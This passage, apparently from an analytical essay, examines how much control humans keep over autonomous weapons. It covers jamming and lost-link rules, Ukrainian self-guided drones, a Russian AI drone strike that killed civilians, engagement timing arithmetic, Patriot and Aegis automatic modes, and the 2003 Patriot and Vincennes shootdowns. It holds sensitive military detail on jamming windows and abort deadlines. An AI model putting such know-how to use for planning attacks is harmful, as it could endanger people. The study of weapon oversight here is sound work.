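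This answers the objection only in part. Suppose an enemy jams for 2 seconds in every 20. If permission returns with the first clean message, the weapon is allowed to attack during most of each cycle. If permission requires 30 unbroken seconds of good signal, it never returns, and the enemy has protected the area by transmitting a tenth of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He uses this to argue against instant recovery, but it is also an argument against a long waiting period. Requiring fresh approval works better, because 18 clean seconds are enough for an operator to look at a picture and answer. But the operator must then respond after every interruption, and someone supervising 40 drones has little attention to spare.

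When a link returns, it may deliver an approval from before the outage together with a later cancellation. Software that handles them one by one could start an attack on the old approval before it gets to the cancellation. It would be safer to discard every approval that predates the outage and to act on any stop order first. Oktenli's article is a design argument and reports no trials, so it doesn't show how much usefulness a weapon would lose under his rule. The basic asymmetry still seems right, because a weapon that waits too long usually misses a target, while one that recovers too early may kill the wrong people.

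### Self-guided final approaches in Ukraine

The most common rule in Ukraine is for a drone that loses contact to keep attacking a target its pilot has already chosen. The CSIS study describes how this works with the VGI-9, a widely used add-on for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live camera feed. In flight, the pilot's screen shows how badly the enemy is jamming the signal. If the signal deteriorates, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. After finding a target, the pilot locks on to it and the drone dives by itself. The pilot can still adjust its course slightly while the link holds, for example towards thinner armour, but the drone continues the dive if the link fails.

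Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are roughly consistent, since a drone that succeeds one time in eight takes eight tries on average. But they draw on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, and the gain depends on the operator's skill. Highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, according to the same study, so it would roughly double their rate. A strike also counts as successful if the drone lands within what crews consider a reasonable radius, so it may still miss a tank's weak point.

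Overcoming jamming accounts for only part of the gain from self-guidance software. The software also makes up for clumsy piloting, signal delays of two to three seconds, and hills and buildings that block the radio signal when a drone descends. Armies would therefore want self-guided attacks even without jamming.

In a September 2026 announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's defence ministry described a more uniform test. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by succeeding in two of three attempts. If every system hit three times in four, about six companies would pass on average, so the result fits the CSIS range. A hit rate of 60 percent would produce four or five passes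 on average, but with only seven companies, that rate is hard to rule out. The ministry's description does not mention jamming.

The technique has spread quickly since the CSIS study, when about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine was buying were AI-enhanced. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use began on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones that hunt supply convoys in 2026. The ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026 and that a person still makes each decision to strike.

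The farther from the target jamming cuts the link, the more time the operator loses in which to abort. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 m around a valuable target. In the earlier worked example, a munition diving at 50 m/s reached its point of no return 350 m out, so a jammer of this kind would cut the link only after it was too late to abort. A slower drone, at 25 m/s, could still turn away at 175 m, so a jammer with a 300 m radius would take away the last 5 seconds in which its operator could stop it. If long-range jamming cut the link as the slower drone locked on from 1 km, the drone would take 40 seconds to arrive, and the operator would lose the first 33, when an abort was still possible.

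An optical fibre avoids much of this. The drone unreels a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries video one way and commands the other, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. FPV drones of this type have reached the battlefield around Kharkiv, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. This is the better answer to jamming for someone who wants to be able to call off an attack, because the operator can watch and intervene until the end. But the thread can snag or break, its spool uses weight that could go to explosive or battery, and the drone can't fly further than its thread. The drone also still needs an operator, and an army short of soldiers may prefer one that doesn't. Like a wire-guided torpedo, a fibre-optic drone needs a rule for what to do when the line breaks.

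### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which nobody chose individual targets. Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), the drones were to fly several kilometres to a set area and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for and attacked targets.

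The people who launched the drones could choose the area and the moment, but they could do nothing after the switch. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video". It is unclear whether anyone could have called the drones back on the way out. The operators planned the lost-link behaviour and gave up contact on purpose, without being forced to by jamming.

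Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to other accounts, two Russian soldiers died. Nobody watched the attacks, so the later flight could show roughly what had been destroyed, but hardly which drone had hit what, what the others had done, or whether anyone had been trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy summed up by saying that everything the drone sees "will be killed".

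Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this story. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he sells drones and wants those rules relaxed. But he is less likely to have invented the story outright, because he was speaking at a press event hosted by his government's embassy and admitting to something that government prohibits.

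Even the date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it at around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, but a smaller local attack in 2024 would fit both accounts. Several headlines call these the first people killed by a fully autonomous weapon. That may be true, but UN investigators had already raised possible attacks of this kind in Libya in 2020. They did not establish whether the drones there had acted alone or killed anyone.

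### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

There is physical evidence for the second case, though Ukraine controls most of it. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. They were running for shelter, according to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026). On 24 August the New York Times published an investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

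The drone flew in a group of about six. According to the investigation retold in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed it to a particular gas station, where its software was to choose the final target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It never reached one, because it failed to get round a building and exploded against a wall, scattering shrapnel nearby.

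After launch, the operators could not see what was happening or stop it, because the autonomous Molniya has a camera and a small computer but no antenna for a control link. Only the defenders could bring one down, and within days of the strike Ukrainian crews reported doing so for the first time, with interceptor drones. In *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, Levytska (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned on 3 July that Russia was using the type in large numbers there and that drone detectors, which listen for radio signals, no longer offered protection.

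The evidence that the drone had no communication link is stronger than the evidence that it chose its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, lists the absence of antennas and of any transmissions from the six drones. Both suggest that nobody was in control, but a simple drone flying to stored coordinates would not transmit either. The claim that this one selected a target depends on its computer, a commercial Nvidia module costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials say the computer's data was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and read in the code which types of object it had been trained to attack. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

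Accounts also differ on what was new about the attack. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) presented it as the first time that AI-operated equipment had killed anyone, which can't be right if the Bakhmut test happened as described. It also wasn't the first attack of this kind on a gas station. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) cites Beskrestnov on strikes in Kharkiv in May with the V2U, the Russian drone that also appears to have no operator link.

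The drone may not even have been autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they had reportedly also selected one gas station, and the tanks there seem to be a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. It was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank along its route, but nobody could have stopped it in either case.

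A working link might not have saved the three people. According to the published account, the drone flew into a building rather than mistaking them for a target, and human pilots also fly into buildings. An operator with live video might have steered around the wall or noticed people running. But the operators had sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, so they might not have called it off.

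## How much time a human has to intervene

A supervisor with a working link and a reliable abort function can still be too late. Whether there is enough time depends on two comparisons:

time to intervene = time until the point of no return − time to detect, classify and display

human control is possible only if time to intervene > time to understand, decide and transmit

The count starts when a sensor could first detect the object. Machines take most of the time in the first line, and people take most of it in the second. The 350 m figure for a diving munition included the operator's reaction and the link delay. The point of no return here leaves them out because the second line already includes them.

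The same comparison applies to a human in the loop, who must approve a shot before the last useful moment to fire, and to a human on the loop, who must veto it while it can still be stopped.

The time to "display" a warning can include the time people take to pass it on, as well as the time it takes to appear on a screen. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to a timeline on the naval history blog Station HYPO, a lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the tactical action officer, who could have ordered a defence. The first missile hit seconds later, before that officer's time to intervene had begun, and the second hit within half a minute. Nearly a fifth of the crew died.

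### A missile coming over the horizon

Ships have little time against missiles that fly just above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. TWZ's *Navy Blasts Supersonic Sea Skimming Target With SM-2 Missiles In Impressive Video* counts such missiles, in their supersonic form, among the most troubling threats to Navy ships for this reason. The distance at which a radar can first pick one up, in kilometres, is roughly

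4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the Earth. For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the result is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. One at 900 m/s takes 31 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 3.6 km away, so that fragments fall short of the ship, and that an interceptor averaging 600 m/s takes 6 seconds to get there. Suppose also that the radar and software take 10 seconds to confirm a track, classify it and display it, and that the officer then needs 8 seconds to understand the display, 3 to decide and 1 to send the order. These are illustrative round numbers.

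| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Last useful launch, before impact | 18 s | 10 s |
| Detect, classify and display | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Time to intervene** | **64 s** | **11 s** |
| Understand, decide and transmit | 12 s | 12 s |
| Time to spare | 52 s | −1 s |

The slower missile leaves the officer enough time to ask a question, wait for the answer and perhaps fire again if the first interceptor misses. The officer responds a second too late to the faster one even without making a mistake, and a real radar may need several more seconds to distinguish the missile from the waves.

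The faster case is realistic. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian missile, the SS-N-27 "Sizzler", whose final stage flies about 20 feet above the sea and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, which is 800 to 900 m/s depending on whether the miles are statute or nautical. A US Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at under a minute. In the example, the time between the radar horizon and the last useful launch is 74 seconds for the slow missile and 21 seconds for the fast one.

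A higher radar gives the ship more time. Doubling the antenna height to 40 m extends the horizon by less than 8 km, or about 8 seconds against the fast missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 235 km for the same target, which is more than four minutes of flight at 900 m/s. The aircraft has to stay in the air, and its radar has to be powerful enough to detect such a small target at that range. But a navy that wants a person to approve each shot would probably gain more from that aircraft than from officers who decide faster.

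The ship could also fire first and let the officer decide whether to abort while the interceptor is flying. If it fires as soon as the 900 m/s missile's track appears on the screen, the missile is still 18.6 km away and the interceptor meets it about 12 seconds later. The officer has most of that time to destroy the interceptor, which is about as long as they would have had to approve the launch, but now the ship is still defended if the officer is too slow. In a false alarm, the ship loses one interceptor if the officer catches the mistake, and may shoot down an airliner if the officer doesn't. The method also requires an interceptor that can be aborted in flight, which rules out shells.

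The time is even shorter for a gun. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the Phalanx a range of "just a couple of miles" against missiles that can travel half a mile to a mile per second, so a missile is within range for two to four seconds. An operator can decide beforehand whether the gun should fire at such a missile, but doesn't have time to start considering it once the missile is in range.

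### Forty drones in two minutes

Slow attackers can also leave operators too little time if enough of them arrive together. Suppose 40 drones come within range over 2 minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge whether each one is hostile and worth shooting at. Judging all 40 takes 800 seconds of work, and each operator has only 120 seconds, so the defenders need at least seven operators.

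Seven operators would be enough only if the drones arrived evenly, each operator stayed busy 95 percent of the time, and no two operators judged the same drone at once. Each drone also has its own deadline. If all 40 appeared together and had to be handled within a minute, each operator could judge only three, so the defenders would need 14 operators.

Few air-defence crews have that many people at the screens. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the Patriot air-defence missile, describes a control station with two consoles. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. At 20 seconds each, the first operator would get through six of the 40 drones. Even with enough operators, the battery would have run short of missiles, because its eight launchers held four each, or 32 in all.

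The answer depends heavily on the 20 seconds. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a window of at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages with lethal force, which it describes as a deliberately conservative minimum. At 5 seconds per drone, two operators could handle all 40. ARI reports that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7. One of the two studies it cites for this tested how quickly drivers in automated cars grasp the traffic around them. That is decent evidence on how fast people take in a scene, but drivers can recognise other vehicles by sight. A radar operator has to infer what a moving symbol is from its speed, height and route, which probably takes longer.

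### Approving a group or a rule

Defenders who can't find seven operators can let one judgement cover several targets. If the 40 drones came in five formations of eight, and an operator needed 30 seconds for each formation, the work would shrink to 150 operator-seconds and two people could do it. But they would be judging each formation as a whole, so they would not separately assess a light aircraft that had strayed into one.

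A rule saves more time, because someone approves a description of a target in advance and software applies it to whatever appears. Operators of Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, set such rules using what the training text *Fire Control Systems* calls "doctrine statements", which specify automatic actions for targets that meet certain conditions. For example, a captain might allow the ship to fire at anything that approaches from the north, below 50 m and faster than 250 m/s, without identifying itself as friendly. Writing the rule takes as long for one missile as for a hundred, and it happens before the attack. However, the captain approves a kind of object without seeing any particular one, and has to think of the exceptions beforehand.

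According to the Patriot manual, the system's computer scores each aircraft every few seconds. It adds points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracts them for suspicious behaviour, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming. It uses the total to classify the aircraft as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. An aircraft that replies correctly to a coded challenge is classified as a "true friend" whatever its score. The computer uses different sets of points for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight could be classified as unknown one day and hostile the next.

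A second setting determines what the computer may do with that label. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically. Under "weapons tight", it may engage hostiles, and under "weapons free" it may also engage unknowns. Commanders can apply different settings to different blocks of airspace, such as "hold" around an area where friendly aircraft refuel. The computer challenges the target once more just before launch, unless the identification equipment isn't working.

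Someone who sets an area to "weapons free" has agreed in advance to shoot at aircraft that nobody has identified. That may be right during a mass attack and terrible an hour later, when airliners are flying again. An operator who approves each target would notice the airliners, but a rule approved in advance stays in force until someone remembers to change it.

### Manual and automatic modes

The American systems that face these deadlines let the crew choose how much to leave to the computer. Aegis and Patriot, like Phalanx, have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators. According to CNAS, both can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

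According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, Phalanx automatically performs every step from detecting a target to judging whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer still does most of this work but stops at a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires the gun. The Ship Self-Defense System, which links the sensors and weapons of American ships without Aegis, offers the same choice between automatic and manual operation for missiles, decoys and jamming.

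| System and mode | If nobody acts | What the operator can still stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | The gun doesn't fire | The whole engagement, by not firing | *Close-In Weapon System Radar* |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun fires | Further fire at a target, but not shells already in the air | *Close-In Weapon System Radar* |
| Ship Self-Defense System, advisory | It only recommends | The whole engagement | *Close-In Weapon System Radar* |
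| Aegis, under an automatic rule | It acts on any target that fits the rule | Later engagements, by changing the rule or taking back control | *Fire Control Systems*, CNAS |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No missile leaves | The launch, and a missile in flight | Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars* |
| Patriot, automatic | The battery fires | The launch, if the operator is quick enough, and a missile in flight | Hawley |

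Patriot's computer calculates how long the operator has left to launch an interceptor, which the manual calls "time-to-last-launch". It subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach whatever the battery is defending. If an aircraft is 100 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 40 seconds, the operator has 60 seconds left. When the time left falls below 10 seconds, the computer sends an alert and moves the target up its list.

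In automatic mode, the crew can also reserve time for a human veto. An "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds sets how long a target must stay on the display before the battery fires. At 0, the operator may have no chance to object before the missile launches. At 30, the battery would fire too late at a target that must be engaged within 20 seconds. A longer setting therefore lowers the risk of a mistaken launch but raises the risk of missing a real threat, and someone has to choose the setting before knowing which targets will appear.

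An operator can still abort a missile after launch, according to John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades. In one crude method described in the US Army manual, the operator disables the radar, which destroys every missile in flight. The battery also loses track of all its targets, including real ones, so an operator with one doubtful engagement and four good ones would hesitate to use this method.

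Hawley mainly criticises the automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement under way. The manual describes many settings, but most take effect before the engagement. He traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had far less other traffic to confuse with a target. According to Hawley, the guidance when Patriot entered service in 1984 was not to use the automatic mode. By 1987 the manual called it the preferred mode for a battalion, because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving back towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach.

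Naval engineers have tended to treat the time an operator takes as a delay to remove. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calls more automation "essential to shorten reaction time". NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, presents automation that "minimizes operator dependency" as a strength of Aegis. This view has merit when a missile is 31 seconds away.

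### Imposed and chosen speed

Much of the case for machine speed comes from examples like the missile at sea, but armies also use fast systems where no such deadline exists. A quick way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the decision took another minute. The ship would be lost. Patriot crews face much the same problem with ballistic missiles, which Hawley considers too fast and complex to engage with a person approving each step. National leaders warned of a nuclear attack also can't extend their deadline, though they have minutes to decide. An attack on a bridge has no such deadline, because the bridge will still be there in a minute and probably next week.

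Approval can also take too long when the deadline is real. After the 2003 accidents, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, allowed them to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley writes that the time available against ballistic missiles was often too short for this, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. In the formula's terms, seeking approval from another headquarters often made the time to decide and transmit longer than the time to intervene.

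NATO's procedure for choosing targets is deliberate and built around points at which a commander decides. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes this as "precisely the tempo that autonomous engagement is designed to outrun". The two are indeed hard to combine. But when the target is fixed, no enemy missile forces a military to act faster than a commander can decide, so acting that fast is a choice.

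Mobile targets leave an intermediate amount of time for a person to intervene. If a missile launcher needs ten minutes to fire and drive away, an attacker has to destroy it within those ten minutes. That is too short for a headquarters that takes an hour to decide, but it gives a person far more than a few seconds to check the target. The drone or aircraft often needs most of that time to reach the launcher, so the person can continue checking during the flight, as long as the weapon still accepts an abort order.

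Commanders have reasons to strike even fixed targets quickly. An attacker who hits command posts and airfields in the first hours may catch aircraft on the ground, before the enemy can disperse them. ARI, which wants stricter limits on autonomy, accepts that the side that observes and decides faster has an advantage. But a force with enough reviewers can keep up a high tempo without rushing the review of each target. If an air force plans to strike 1,000 fixed targets in a day and wants a person to spend 20 minutes reviewing each, the reviews will take 333 hours, or 14 reviewers on duty around the clock. With three shifts, that is about 42 people, a small number for a campaign of that size. Trained analysts are scarce, and some targets need days of research. Even so, a 20-second limit on reviewing a fixed target mostly reflects how many people the force chose to assign, rather than a physical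 constraint.

ARI's proposal partly follows this distinction. It exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, and lets operational commanders waive the limit if they notify Congress. For everything else the minimum is 5 seconds, whether the target is a moving vehicle or a concrete bunker. Five seconds may be enough to notice that a picture shows a bus, but it is too short to check whether a building's use has changed since its file was written.

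### How much faster the engagement cycle has become

Recent claims about AI and the speed of targeting are much less precise than the calculations above. *Beyond the horizon* (Taylor, 2025), an article in the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems*, reported that AI on naval radars now separates real threats from false alarms "in seconds rather than minutes". The claim covers only one step of the cycle, classification, and the article names no ship and cites no test result to support it. "Minutes" can't describe how older ships handled incoming missiles, since Phalanx has worked in seconds for decades. The claim may well be true of a radar screen full of birds, fishing boats and small drones.

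ARI describes the use of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, during the war in Iran in early 2026. It says automated targeting reportedly allowed strikes on a large number of targets at a tempo that people alone could not have sustained, citing a podcast discussion among defence analysts from 2 March. ARI also writes that "recent reporting" shows AI speeding up target generation, but its footnote cites an article from 2014 and a report from 2016, which are too old to be evidence about 2026. ARI does not say how long the targeting cycle took before or after the software arrived.

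The higher tempo is still plausible, because software sorts large amounts of imagery far faster than people do. Its effect on human review is harder to determine. ARI notes that the same operations produced targeting errors and that it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations.

A faster cycle can give the supervisor more time. In the ship example, the officer facing the 900 m/s missile had 11 seconds and needed 12. If better software cut detection, classification and display from 10 seconds to 3, the officer would have 18 seconds, enough to approve the shot. Taylor's claim, if it holds up, describes this kind of improvement. The officer can have all the time the software saves when the deadline depends on the enemy's missile, but when commanders set the pace, they can use that time to attack more targets instead.

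The length of the whole cycle is therefore a poor measure of how much time a human has to intervene. Suppose a force used to take 60 minutes from finding a target to striking it, including 5 minutes of human review, and now takes 10 minutes. It could report the same improvement whether the review still takes 5 minutes or has shrunk to 20 seconds.

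## How well people supervise fast systems

A supervisor with enough time and a working abort control may still let a mistaken attack go ahead. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The following year Major General Michael Vane, who ran the US Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's research into the accidents, came to think it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

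### Boredom, trust and the minute of panic

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study of the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

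Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. People may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment with students using a simple flight simulator. Some students had only their instruments, which were accurate. Others also had a computer aid they knew was imperfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, its users followed the advice about 65 percent of the time.

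After a long quiet spell, a supervisor also has to work out what is happening before judging it. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. In the earlier example of a ship under missile attack, the officer needed 12 seconds to understand, decide and transmit. An officer as slow as the slowest driver would miss the deadline before starting to think about the missile, so an average reaction time is a poor guide to whether a particular person will be quick enough.

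### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a coded identification challenge and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

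Most of the causes predated the engagement. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and never saw the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it chose its own targets.

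According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. The difference matters because the inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. If the crew had a minute, they could have waited, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

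The battery's mode is also unclear. The British account says the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board (2005) describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". A US investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that batteries in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April the precaution contributed to the next accident. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in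 automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary differs slightly. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which labelled it as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more confident, and in this account somebody at the centre decided to fire and ordered the launch of two missiles.

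Either way, the crews' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A second check helps only if it uses different information. Three observers who each make a certain mistake one time in 100 will all make it together one time in a million if their errors are independent, but perhaps as often as one time in 100 if the errors share a cause, such as interference or a label that appears on all their screens.

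An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had taught them. Central Command disciplined nobody. The case is awkward for anyone who relies on aborts, because the interceptor could be stopped in flight but the people in charge believed they were shooting at a missile.

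Patriot's record shows how hard the operators' task was. The Defense Science Board counts nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The system hit friendly aircraft on two of those flights, about one in 20,000, but those two mistakes made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. An operator could therefore have good reason to trust the system about almost every aircraft but less reason to trust it when it recommends firing.

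### What the Army changed

The Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now teach operators to question the computer's classification of a target. A new battalion-level coordination centre was meant to take over the firing decisions that two people in a van had previously made.

Hawley judged that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new software and the new centre in 2006. He adds that the test crews had trained poorly, so the test doesn't show what a well-prepared crew could do. A decade later he found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they were really proficient.

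Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the skills they needed to keep track of all other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Automation can weaken people's skills while leaving them the most difficult decisions.

### USS Vincennes

People made the opposite kind of mistake on 3 July 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf even though the ship's Aegis system had tracked it correctly. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* records that the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, was on a routine flight to Dubai in a designated airway, and that all 290 people on board died.

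The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the engagement from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at high speed, with one of its two guns jammed, when the Airbus took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that military jets also used. Early on, an operator picked up a single identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left the equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the Airbus with it. The signal never returned, and the ship's main radar system held only a civilian-type code for the aircraft, but the air-defence team did not reconsider the identification.

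The most puzzling error concerned altitude. When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, the petty officer who passed on track information began reporting that it was descending, although the display at his own station would have shown it climbing steadily. He repeated the report whenever he could speak on the ship's internal circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same data on a console directly in front of him, but he did not look at it and told the captain that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

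A medical team suggested that the crew's memories differed from the tapes because of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are certain they are facing an attack may perceive what they expect an attack to look like and reject what doesn't fit. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines another possibility, that the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. Anyone who looked up the wrong number would have read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. That would shift part of the blame from the crew's state of mind to the system's numbering.

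The crew had little time, but more than a supersonic missile would have allowed. Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, according to a passage of the report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, and the general who reviewed the case estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Reading an altitude takes a few seconds, so the crew had time to check the data, but nobody with attention to spare did so.

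The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. He found no culpable conduct on board and opposed even a private letter of censure for the air-defence officer. His view is hard to rule out, though he was the head of the armed forces whose ship had fired. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

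Crowe also criticised the displays. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating vital information from the rest.

### Safeguard or source of error

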